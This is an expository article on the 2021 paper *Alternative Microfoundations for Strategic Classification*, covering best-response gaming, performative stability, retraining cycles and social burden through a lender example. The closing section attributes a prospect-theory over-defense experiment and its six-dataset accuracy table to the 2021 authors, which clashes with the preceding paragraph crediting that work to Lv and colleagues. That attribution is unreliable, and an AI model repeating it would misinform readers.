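# Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification: the 2021 paper by Meena Jagadeesan, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt

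## Classifiers that change the behaviour they measure

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning that studies how people change their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. A classifier here is a rule that accepts or rejects people, and features are the recorded facts about a person that the rule uses. A lender that announces a minimum credit score gives applicants a reason to raise their scores, and a school that publishes its admission criterion gives parents a reason to try to meet it. The designer of such a rule needs a model of how people will respond, and most researchers in the field have assumed that people know the rule exactly and respond optimally.

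Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argued in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the usual assumption that people respond perfectly to a classifier predicts patterns in data that often fail to appear, makes retraining look unstable and leads to needlessly harsh thresholds. They proposed instead a model in which people respond imperfectly.

All three authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time, Jagadeesan as a doctoral student and Mendler-Dünner as a postdoctoral fellow. The criticism came from inside the field. Hardt had co-written one of the papers that established the usual assumption, and he and Mendler-Dünner had both worked on the framework that the 2021 paper uses to criticise that assumption. They published a short version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2021. The full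 version numbers its results from 1 to 14.

### Microfoundations

The word "microfoundations" in the title comes from macroeconomics. Economists used to estimate large statistical models from past data and then use them to simulate various policies and see which did best. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, that the estimated relationships summarise decisions people made under the old policy. A new policy changes people's circumstances and therefore their decisions, so the relationships in the model change too.

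One of Lucas's cases was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his account, sellers see the price in their own market and have to guess how much of a rise is general inflation. They produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as average inflation holds steady, an economist will find a dependable link between inflation and output in the data. A government that tries to exploit the link by raising inflation permanently gets no lasting extra output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate.

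Many economists concluded that they should start from assumptions about what individuals want and know, derive what each would do under any given policy, and add up the results. These assumptions are called microfoundations. Lucas's equations forecast the effect of a new policy only if people know the parameters that describe the policy, a condition that matters a good deal for classifiers. He granted that there had been many periods when people did not know the parameters, and that there would be many more.

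### The standard model

Strategic classification took over this method along with its most common assumption, a person who has perfect information and maximises utility. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result "standard microfoundations". A person with features x picks the new features x′ that maximise

γ f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here f is the classifier, and f(x′) equals 1 if it accepts someone with features x′ and 0 if it rejects them. The positive number γ is the value of acceptance to that person. The function c(x, x′) is the cost of changing one's features from x to x′, in money, time or effort. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt assume only that this cost varies continuously, is zero when the features stay the same, and increases as they move further in the same direction. The classifier depends on a parameter θ, which in the simplest case is a minimum score.

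Because f takes only two values, the maximisation has a simple solution. Someone the classifier already accepts stays put, because moving would have a cost and no benefit. Someone it rejects moves to the lowest-cost point at which it would accept them if that cost is less than γ, and otherwise stays put. The formula therefore relies on two separate assumptions, that people know where the boundary is and that they can move exactly to it, so nobody in the model tries to gain acceptance and fails.

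An early version of the model comes from spam filtering. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, treated an email provider and the senders of email as players in a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. The provider commits to a filter. The senders, modelled as a single player, then rewrite their messages and incur a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the old message and the new one. Much of the earlier work had assumed an opponent who wants only to damage the filter. Brückner and Scheffer's opponent has its own interests, such as profit, which conflict with the provider's but are not their exact opposite. They also state that their solution is optimal only if the senders act rationally and choose the reply that is best for them.

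*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the game to applicants instead of spammers. Its opening example is a school that wants to use the number of books in a household, which correlates strongly with a pupil's success. Books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy them without reading them. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then changes his features at a cost known to both. Jury succeeds when her decision on the altered features matches the true label of the original ones. The two decisions are written as +1 and −1, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, and Contestant changes his features whenever he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Apart from the change of scale, this is the response in the formula above.

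They did not assume that their model was exact. In experiments on review spam from a Brazilian social network, they varied the amount of gaming above and below what their theory predicted, and their algorithm was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. This is some evidence that the algorithm tolerates errors in the model, though it comes from one dataset and concerns only accuracy. Their theorems still require Contestant to respond optimally, and most later work kept this requirement, including work on the burden that strategic behaviour places on applicants and on the effects of keeping a rule secret. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the usual formulation of strategic classification as a Stackelberg game in which Contestant always gives the best response.

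### Performative prediction

A second line of research models how the population responds to a classifier without specifying individual motives. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that alter what they predict. Their example is a bank that judges an applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and labels that results from deploying the classifier with parameter θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every classifier.

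Write E(θ, φ) for the error that classifier θ makes on the data that classifier φ produces. Three definitions follow.

- A classifier θ is performatively optimal if it minimises E(θ, θ), the error after people have responded to it.
- A classifier φ is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower E(θ, φ). It is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so those data give its owner no reason to replace it.
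- Repeated retraining means deploying φ, finding the θ that minimises E(θ, φ), deploying that θ, and so on. Stable classifiers are the points at which this process comes to rest.

A stable parameter can differ from the optimal one, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so raising the prediction also raises the true probability, but by less. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε), about 0.222, and when X = +1 the predicted and true probabilities are both 72.2%. The parameter with the lowest squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25. When X = +1, it predicts 75%, while the true probability is 72.5%. The exaggerated prediction has a lower error overall because it pushes the true probability further from 50%, which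 makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning.

Retraining may also never settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction jump between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function (the measure of error) is smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with no flat stretches, and if a small change in θ shifts the data by a small enough amount. The theorem does not cover the case Jagadeesan and colleagues study, because they count each decision as simply right or wrong, and that measure is not convex. They therefore also use a weaker notion, in which a classifier is locally stable if it is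 at a local minimum or stationary point of the error on the data it produces.

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. Each person in the original population chooses new features by solving the maximisation in the standard model, but keeps their old label. The resulting distribution of features and labels is D(θ), and the performatively optimal classifier is the Jury's best move in the Stackelberg game.

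The approaches differ in where they make assumptions. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), work on performative prediction assumes a certain smoothness in how data respond, while other models begin from people's utility functions. A designer who starts from individuals can calculate D(θ) for a rule that nobody has yet deployed, as well as the burden the rule would place on the people subject to it, but both calculations are only as good as the assumptions about individuals. A designer who starts from D(θ) need not assume anything about people's motives, but without further assumptions can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ, and cannot tell from the distribution alone what each person gave up to reach their place in it.

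The smoothness that the population approach assumes can depend on fine details of individual behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit applicants who want the lowest possible predicted risk of default. The applicants' benefit rises steadily as the prediction falls, and their cost grows with the square of the change in their features. Under those assumptions, every applicant shifts their features by the same amount, and a slightly different classifier moves the population only slightly. An applicant who faces a yes-or-no decision has no such steady incentive, because moving closer to the boundary brings no benefit unless they cross it.

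Jagadeesan and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They still derive the population's behaviour from a model of the individual, because a designer needs this to anticipate the effects of a rule, but they judge each model partly by the population it produces.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score x, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with score x would repay with probability x. A positive label means that the applicant would repay. The lender accepts everyone who scores at or above a threshold θ. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, so γ = 1, and moving one's score by d costs 5d. Nobody moves further than 0.2, because a move of that size costs as much as acceptance is worth.

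These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, but the example has the same structure as the one-dimensional setting in which Jagadeesan and colleagues prove many of their results. That setting has a single feature and a threshold rule, and the chance of a positive label rises with the feature, passing one half somewhere within the range of possible thresholds.

If nobody responds to the rule, the lender makes two kinds of mistake. Below the threshold it turns away people who would have repaid, who make up θ²/2 of the population. Above it, it accepts people who will default, another (1 − θ)²/2. The two add up to

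¼ + (θ − ½)²,

so the best threshold is 0.5, with an error of 25%. No other threshold does better, because the score carries only limited information. An applicant at 0.5 is as likely to default as to repay.

If applicants follow the standard model and the lender keeps its threshold at 0.5, an applicant at 0.35 needs another 0.15 to be accepted. The cost of that change is 0.75 and the benefit is 1, so she moves to 0.5 and stops there. An applicant at 0.25 would face a cost of 1.25, so he stays where he is. The lender therefore accepts everyone whose original score was above 0.3, as if it had set its threshold there and nobody had responded. Its error rate rises to ¼ + 0.2², or 29%.

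The applicant who went from 0.35 to 0.5 still repays with probability 0.35. Labels do not change when scores do, so all movement in the example is gaming rather than improvement. Perdomo and colleagues describe this assumption as the convention in the literature, and Jagadeesan and colleagues follow it. The assumption is restrictive, because someone who pays off a debt to raise a credit score may well become a safer borrower. A separate group of papers is about how to design rules that encourage such changes.

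## What the standard model predicts, and what people do

If the lender in the worked example sets its threshold at 0.5, the standard model predicts that everyone who started with a score between 0.3 and 0.5 will move up to exactly 0.5. That leaves nobody in that range and puts 20% of all applicants at the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that this clustering does not depend on the numbers in the example. If people follow the standard model and any positive fraction of them respond to a classifier, the resulting distribution cannot be continuous.

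In the standard model, people change their features only to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose an applicant does this and ends up past the boundary. The straight line from her old features to her new ones crosses the boundary at an earlier point, where the classifier would also have accepted her. Stopping there would have taken less effort, so someone who maximises utility would have done so. Each person therefore either stays put or moves exactly onto the boundary, which is a single point with one feature and a line or curve with two. A continuous distribution puts no share of the population on such a thin set, but under the standard model everyone who moves ends up on it.

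The gap has a similar explanation. Someone just below the boundary can cross it for almost nothing, so nobody stays there.

Two common variants of the model change this pattern less than one might expect. The first lets costs differ between people, which affects who moves but not where they move to. If the cost per point were twice as high for half the applicants in the example, they could move only 0.1 instead of 0.2, but there would still be a pile at 0.5 and nobody between 0.4 and 0.5. The gap does depend on costs having an upper limit. Without one, people for whom no move is worthwhile would remain just below the threshold, though the pile would still be there.

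The second variant lets people choose any response that is nearly optimal. An applicant who accepts a utility within 0.1 of the best achievable may overshoot the threshold by up to 0.02, which spreads out the pile at the threshold. But an applicant at 0.49 who stays put or stops at 0.495 gives up nearly the whole value of acceptance, which is more than any small tolerance allows. The gap therefore shrinks but still runs from 0.32 to 0.5.

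### Credit scores, restaurant ratings and exams

Jagadeesan and colleagues compare these predictions with data from three settings. The first is consumer credit, where they use a 2003 dataset of FICO scores that had appeared in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan. Yet the distribution looks continuous and covers the whole range, with no cluster at 620 and no gap below it.

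The second is Yelp, which rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star. The displayed rating affects how many customers come, so a restaurant just short of a rounding threshold has a reason to post fake reviews. In *Learning from the Crowd* (2012), Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found no significant break in the distribution of ratings at the thresholds.

Neither dataset refutes the standard model by itself, because Proposition 1 makes an exception for a population that does not respond. If faking reviews is too costly or too risky, rational restaurant owners will not fake them, and the distribution of ratings will stay smooth. Anderson and Magruder needed a smooth distribution because they estimated the effect of an extra half star by comparing restaurants just above and just below a rounding threshold, and that comparison is fair only if owners have not pushed their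 restaurants over the threshold. The same histogram is therefore consistent with owners gaming imprecisely or hardly gaming at all. The credit data have a further weakness because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use information besides the score, and different lenders may use different cutoffs. But several cutoffs would produce several smaller piles, and the data do not show those either.

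New York's high school exit exams are more informative because the pattern of scores changed when the grading rules did. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie and colleagues studied them in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, published in 2019. Students, teachers and schools all had a stake in whether a student reached certain cutoffs. Before the state reformed its grading procedures in 2012, the distribution of scores had sharp breaks at those cutoffs, because teachers who graded the exams deliberately raised some scores to just above them. The reforms largely removed teachers' opportunity to do this, and the breaks disappeared. Students still wanted to pass and could still study, but they could not choose to score exactly the pass mark.

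A sharp break also appeared in Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who could receive social benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported that the break emerged exactly at the eligibility threshold, around the time local officials obtained the scoring formula. This is evidence against any general claim that real distributions are smooth. In both countries, scores piled up at the cutoff when the people recording them knew where it was and could adjust the number directly. The standard model describes that situation well, but it describes applicants and students less well because their efforts affect the score only indirectly.

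### Experiments on how people respond

Experiments can avoid the ambiguity of smooth data because researchers know what people were told and can see what they did. Among such experiments, Jagadeesan and colleagues rely most on a pre-registered field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), who built a smartphone app that imitated those used to grant small digital loans. The app estimated participants' incomes from their behaviour, and participants earned a reward if it classified them as high earners. Those who saw the coefficients of the decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the coefficients often failed to change their behaviour in the right direction.

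Modelling incentives can evidently be useful even if people respond to them erratically. In the later version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) estimated how costly each behaviour was to manipulate and built decision rules that accounted for those costs. Their rules outperformed ones that ordinary machine learning produced.

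A more recent study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), tests the mental arithmetic on its own. In September 2024, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. Each participant saw an accurate bar chart of the weight the system gave to each part of the application and had ten hours to divide among the parts. The first four hours on any part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. The application had either two parts or four, and their weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

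| Application | Participants | Found the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

The mistakes were systematic. When the weights were unequal, participants spent too little time on the most important part, by an average of 2.1 hours out of ten with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 put time into the least important part, where any time was wasted. Ebrahimi and colleagues worked out that, at a threshold, such misjudgements would lead some people to stop short and others to go further than necessary. Some would not try, because they wrongly believed either that they were already in or that they had no chance. But the participants had only a score to raise, with no threshold to reach, and they received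 a flat hourly rate however well they did. The study is good evidence that people misjudge a rule they can see, but weaker evidence about how they behave when a loan or a college place depends on it.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares a rational model with one based on prospect theory, using two datasets of human responses from the same research, one about hiring and one about medical treatment. Prospect theory is a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more than equal gains and misjudge probabilities. The average distance between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.297 with the rational model to 0.148 with the prospect-theory model for hiring, and from 0.267 to 0.181 for medical treatment. The prospect-theory model would probably fit somewhat better just because it has several extra parameters, but halving the distance for hiring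 is a large improvement.

Some results are more favorable to the standard assumption. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated applicants who follow a large language model's advice. They created 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including loans, hiring and law school admission, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each applicant should divide their effort, without showing the language models the decision rule. On average, applicants who followed the advice improved their scores about as much as a rational model predicted, and sometimes more, though they spread their effort more evenly across features and differed more from one another. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rational model is a reasonable stand-in at the population level. However, their version of it rewards every increase in an applicant's score, whether or not the applicant crosses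 a threshold. It would therefore not produce a pile of applicants at the threshold, so the agreement on averages does not contradict Proposition 1.

That simulation involved no human subjects, and Xie and colleagues call it an open question how well the best-response model fits reality. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) also lists evaluation on real humans as future work. The evidence so far that individuals respond imprecisely is fairly strong. There is much less evidence on how whole populations are distributed around a real cutoff that researchers know many people were trying to cross.

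### Why retraining does not settle

The pile and the gap also affect what happens when the lender retrains. In Proposition 2, a fraction p of people, chosen at random, are non-strategic and the rest follow the standard model. Locally stable thresholds exist when p is 0 or 1, but not for any value in between.

In the worked example with p = 0, the pile at a threshold θ consists of everyone who started between θ − 0.2 and θ, so on average they repay with probability θ − 0.1. If that is below one half, the lender does better by moving the threshold just above the pile and rejecting everyone in it. Otherwise, the lender gains nothing by raising the threshold, and lowering it slightly makes no difference because there are no applicants in the gap just below. Every threshold from 0.6 upwards is therefore locally stable, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 are also performatively stable. Above 0.7, some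 applicants below the gap are more likely than not to repay, so the lender could reduce its error on the data by lowering the threshold far enough to accept them.

If some people are non-strategic, they are scattered through the gap, and at any threshold above 0.5 those just below it are more likely to repay than to default. The lender can accept them by lowering the threshold a little, which appears from the data to have no downside because no strategic applicants are in the gap. So no threshold above 0.5 is stable, however few non-strategic people there are. At 0.5 or below, the pile is still full of likely defaulters, so the lender wants to raise the threshold.

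The proof of Proposition 2 also gives the path that retraining follows. After deploying a threshold θ between 0.5 and 0.6, the lender has only two candidates for the best fit to its data: a threshold just above the pile, or 0.5. Rejecting someone who repays with probability x instead of accepting them changes the expected error by x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. Adding this up over everyone whom the two candidates treat differently gives

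Z(θ) = p(θ − 0.5)² + (1 − p) × 0.4(θ − 0.6).

The first term is the loss from rejecting non-strategic people between 0.5 and θ. The second is the effect of rejecting the pile, which is negative (a gain for the lender) as long as θ is below 0.6. When Z is negative, the lender moves its threshold to just above the pile, and when Z is positive, it returns the threshold to 0.5.

With 10% non-strategic people, Z reaches zero at about 0.597. Starting from a threshold of 0.5, the lender sees a cluster of applicants of whom only 40% repay, and raises the threshold slightly to exclude them. The strategic applicants move up to the new threshold, and the lender raises it again. This continues until the threshold passes 0.597, when the best fit drops back to 0.5. From its current data, the lender expects an error of 25.9% at the lower threshold. Once it deploys that threshold, strategic applicants move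 down to it from the old one, others who could not reach the old one move up to it, and the error is 28.6%. The cycle then repeats. With 50% non-strategic people, the best fit drops back at 0.583, and this point approaches 0.6 as their share falls towards zero.

How fast the threshold climbs depends on how finely the lender can set it. With steps of 0.01, it takes ten rounds to reach the top, and with steps of 0.001, it takes nearly a hundred. With unlimited precision, a best fit may not exist, because for any new threshold the lender picks, one slightly closer to the pile of applicants would be better.

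Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 people over 300 rounds of retraining. The threshold converged when everyone was strategic and oscillated widely when 1% were not. They conclude that the standard model is an unreliable basis for studying retraining. This seems right as a claim about the model, since a tiny change in its assumptions reverses its prediction. The implications for actual lenders are less clear. In the example with 1% non-strategic people, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would correct only about one decision in ten thousand on the lender's data. A lender that ignored improvements smaller than one decision in five thousand would raise its threshold almost to 0.6 and keep it there.

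### Aggregate smoothness

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose looking for models of behaviour that do not produce these breaks. They call the property they want aggregate smoothness. E(θ, φ) is the error of classifier θ on the data that classifier φ produces, and aggregate smoothness requires its derivative with respect to θ to exist and to vary continuously with both θ and φ.

For threshold rules on a single feature, Proposition 6 gives two conditions that are together sufficient. Write g(x, y; φ) for the density of people with score x and label y after the lender deploys φ. This density must be continuous in x, and at each x it must vary continuously with φ. Raising the threshold slightly above θ rejects the people whose score is θ, which is a mistake for those who would repay and a correction for those who would default. So the derivative is

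g(θ, 1; φ) − g(θ, 0; φ),

and it is continuous if the densities are. A pile at θ has no density, and the error jumps there. This also prevents the lender from retraining by gradient descent, in which it would repeatedly take a small step down the slope of the error, because at the pile there is no slope to follow.

Theorem 7 states that aggregate smoothness guarantees a locally stable classifier. The proof imagines a lender that deploys θ, measures the slope of the error on the resulting data, takes one small step downhill, and returns to the nearest allowed value if the step took it outside the permitted range. Under aggregate smoothness, where the lender ends up depends continuously on where it started. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At such a point the slope is zero, or else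 the classifier is at the edge of the permitted range and the error falls only in directions that lead outside it. (The printed proof adds the slope where a downhill step should subtract it, but the argument works once the sign is corrected.)

This guarantee covers only a point of zero slope, which can be a maximum of the error instead of a minimum. At a maximum, the lender could see from its own data that every nearby threshold is better. Even a local minimum may not be the best fit overall, and if it isn't, a lender that refits from scratch would leave it immediately. Brouwer's theorem also gives no method for reaching the fixed point, so Theorem 7 does not rule out cycles.

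The theorem does provide robustness to non-strategic people. Proposition 8 shows that if a model of behaviour has aggregate smoothness, so does any mixture of it with non-strategic people, as long as the error on the unmanipulated data is continuously differentiable. This is because the error on a mixed population is the weighted average of the errors on its two parts, and a weighted average of smooth functions is smooth. A locally stable classifier therefore exists for every p, whereas under the standard model it exists only when everyone is strategic or no one is. The noisy response model, for example, has aggregate smoothness. Aggregate smoothness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, since the standard model lacks it and still has stable thresholds when everyone is strategic.

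With any mixture of strategic and non-strategic people, the worked example has no stable threshold, even though it meets the smoothness condition from earlier work on performative prediction. That condition requires the distribution map to be Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move people's data to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, if the lender raises its threshold by 0.01, most of the pile moves up by 0.01 and about 1% of applicants fall back by roughly 0.2, so scores move by less than 0.004 on average.

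The Lipschitz condition was enough in the earlier theorems because they used smooth, strongly convex measures of error, which change only slightly when someone's data changes slightly. When each decision counts as either right or wrong, moving applicants from just below a threshold to just above it hardly changes the distribution in Wasserstein distance, but it reverses the decision on every one of them.

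## The price of designing for perfectly rational people

A lender that retrains reacts to gaming after it has happened. It could instead predict how applicants will respond to each possible threshold and choose the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error once they have responded. If the lender in the worked example believes the standard model, the calculation is short. Applicants can afford to raise their scores by up to 0.2, so a threshold θ admits everyone who started at θ − 0.2 or above, and the error is

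¼ + (θ − 0.7)².

The best threshold is therefore 0.7. An applicant who started at 0.5 would have to spend 1 to reach it, which is what acceptance is worth to her, and anyone who started lower would have to spend more. The lender accepts the same people it would have accepted at 0.5 if nobody gamed, and its error returns to 25%.

The higher threshold burdens applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.7. They make up a fifth of the total, and each is more likely to repay than to default. A lender that expected no gaming would accept them as they are, but under the higher threshold they must spend 0.5 on average to get the same loan, and this doesn't make them more likely to repay. If the lender is wrong and nobody games, it rejects them all, although 60% of them would have repaid. Its error is then 29%, the same as if it had kept the threshold at 0.5 and everyone had gamed.

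### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of what a rule demands of the people it ought to accept. Social burden is the average minimum cost that people whose true label is positive would have to pay to be accepted:

Burden(θ) = E[ min { c(x, x′) : f(x′) = 1 } | y = 1 ].

Someone the classifier already accepts counts as zero. In the worked example, an applicant with score x below the threshold must spend 5(θ − x), and scores among people who would repay have density 2x. The burden is therefore the integral of 5(θ − x) · 2x from 0 to θ, which is (5/3)θ³. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the burden from 0.21 to 0.57.

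Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds whenever people respond optimally and features that indicate a higher chance of a positive label are harder to reach. As the threshold rises from the best value without gaming to the best value with it, accuracy and burden both increase. Beyond that point, accuracy falls and the burden keeps growing. In the example, the thresholds worth considering therefore run from 0.5 to 0.7. Most earlier work had considered only the two ends of this range, and Milli and colleagues argued that institutions should usually choose a threshold in between.

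The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose two groups have the same scores and repayment rates, but each point costs one group twice as much. That group's burden is then twice as high, and the gap between the groups grows from 0.21 to 0.57 as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap can also widen when each point costs both groups the same. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, and they showed that raising the threshold widens the gap in such a case.

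### Why the standard model is the strictest

Milli and colleagues assumed a designer who believes the standard model and asked which threshold that designer should choose. Jagadeesan and colleagues asked how the best threshold changes with the model. They considered all models of behaviour that meet two conditions, which they call expenditure monotonicity:

- Nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth to them. On its own, this is called the expenditure constraint.
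- Lowering the threshold never costs anyone acceptance.

Non-strategic people and people who follow the standard model meet both conditions. Someone who always aims slightly too high or too low can also meet them. Proposition 3 states that, in the one-feature setting, the optimal threshold for a population of people who meet both conditions is never higher than for a population that follows the standard model.

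The proof compares the standard model's threshold with any higher one, say 0.7 with 0.8 in the example. Applicants who started below 0.5 would have to spend more than 1 to reach either threshold. The expenditure constraint rules that out, so the lender rejects all of them in both cases. Among applicants who started at 0.5 or above, the lender accepts at 0.7 everyone it would accept at 0.8, because lowering the threshold never costs anyone acceptance. It may accept some others too, but these are at least as likely to repay as to default. The error at 0.7 is therefore no higher than at 0.8, whatever mixture of people the population contains. (If several thresholds tie, the proposition refers to the lowest.)

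The standard model also leads to the highest social burden (Corollary 4), because with costs fixed, the burden depends only on the threshold and increases with it.

The difference can be large. If a fraction p of applicants never game and the rest follow the standard model, the error is

¼ + p(θ − 0.5)² + (1 − p)(θ − 0.7)²,

and the best threshold is 0.7 − 0.2p. When half the applicants are non-strategic, the lender should choose 0.6, which gives an error of 26% and a burden of 0.36. A lender that expects everyone to game chooses 0.7 and gets an error of 27% and a burden of 0.57, so the mistake hurts both sides.

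### How far the result extends

Proposition 3 compares models that share the same costs and the same value of acceptance, so it does not cover a lender that gets those numbers wrong. If raising a score by d really costs 4d instead of 5d, applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.25. The best threshold under the standard model is then 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 is too lenient.

An institution may also be able to change what acceptance is worth. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) treats the stakes of a decision, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, as part of the design. In the worked example, halving the value of acceptance would halve the distance people are willing to move, and the standard model's threshold would fall to 0.6 with no change in error. Penn and Patty also let people's behaviour change their true labels. A strict rule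 might then lead some people who would have defaulted to repay, which could justify part of its burden.

The proof of Proposition 3 also assumes that people with the same features respond in the same way on average, whatever their true label. Without this assumption, the extra people a lender accepts by lowering its threshold might be mostly future defaulters, even if most people with their scores repay. Jagadeesan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a designer anticipating behaviour knows no more about true labels than the features reveal. A designer might have to make the assumption for that reason, but people who do not intend to repay may well be more willing to falsify an application. The conclusion can still hold if the two groups respond differently. In the worked example, the best threshold is 0.6 if only future defaulters game.

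The restriction to one feature matters more. With several features, the designer chooses weights as well as a threshold, so it may be impossible to say which of two rules is stricter. People who misjudge the weights can also violate the monotonicity condition. Suppose a college gives one exam 90% of the weight and another 10%, and an applicant with marks of 50 and 60 believes the weights are 60% and 40%. Her score is 51, but she thinks it is 54. If the threshold is 53, she does nothing and the college rejects her. If it is 62, she thinks she is 8 points short and raises her first mark by just over 13, because she believes that exam counts more. Her true score rises by 12 to 63, so the higher threshold gets her accepted.

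Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that such misjudgements can leave a firm worse off than if everyone were rational. This happens when many qualified people change their features too little or never try, while many unqualified people change theirs more than they need to and are accepted. So when a classifier uses several features, its designer cannot assume that people who game it badly are easier to deal with.

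Social burden is a limited measure of harm because it counts the cost of reaching the threshold even for people who would not spend that much. An applicant who would repay but has a score of 0.1 adds a cost of 3 at a threshold of 0.7, though she would never spend more than 1. Under the standard model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases average spending among people who would repay from 0.07 to 0.11, or by about half, while the burden nearly triples. Milli and colleagues chose social burden because it does not depend on how people respond. They also considered a measure that does, the average benefit of acceptance minus the money spent. For people who would repay, this falls from 0.84 to 0.64 in the example, so the stricter rule is also worse by this measure.

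Burden also leaves out money people waste. An applicant at 0.6 who aims for 0.65 when the threshold is 0.7 spends 0.25 and is still rejected, but she adds the same 0.5 to the burden as she would if she had stayed at 0.6. Corollary 4 therefore compares how demanding the rules are and does not show that people who respond imperfectly end up better off.

### Accuracy and side effects

Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on the moral premise that a designer with several plausible models should not pick the one with the worst side effects. One can object that a model of behaviour is a prediction, so a designer should choose it for its accuracy. Concern for applicants would then belong in the objective, where everyone can see its weight. A lender that believes the standard model but minimises its error plus one ninth of the burden would choose a threshold of 0.6.

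Recent work on recourse, the advice rejected people receive on how to reverse a decision, takes this approach. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that targets burden directly. On real datasets, the method lowered the burden for every group without reducing overall accuracy.

However, a designer who includes burden in the objective still needs an accurate model. If nobody games, the lender that weights the burden by one ninth should choose a threshold of about 0.45. Under the standard model it would choose 0.6, because that model exaggerates how much a strict rule improves accuracy.

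The best reply to the objection relies on accuracy alone, so a lender can accept it without sharing the moral premise. Suppose the lender thinks it equally likely that everyone games perfectly and that nobody games. Its expected error at each threshold is the same as for a population in which half the people game perfectly and half don't game at all, so its best choice is 0.6. The same reasoning works for any set of models that satisfy the conditions of Proposition 3, however likely the lender considers each one, because a mixture of such populations satisfies them too. Under those conditions, doubt about the standard model can lower the best threshold but never raise it.

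Doubt may also shrink with time. Milli and colleagues point out that people learn to game a rule gradually, as self-published romance authors did when they traded tips in private chat groups on how to exploit Amazon's recommendations. They suggest that an institution could start with the threshold that would be best if nobody gamed the rule, then raise it slowly.

### Over-defense and under-defense

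Lv and colleagues model behaviour with prospect theory and conclude that the standard model can err in either direction. In what they call over-defense, a classifier guards against gaming that does not happen and rejects people it should accept, as the lender does at 0.7 if nobody games. In under-defense, people game more than the standard model predicts, and the classifier accepts people it should reject.

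Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt trained one classifier on the assumption that people respond rationally and another on the assumption that they respond as prospect theory predicts, then tested both on simulated people with psychological biases. The second classifier was more accurate on all six datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier expecting rational people | Classifier expecting biased people |
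|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Credit (card default) | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Diabetes | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| German (credit risk) | 68.2% | 79.4% |
| Spam | 78.4% | 89.3% |
| Synthetic (payment fraud) | 73.2% | 85.2% |

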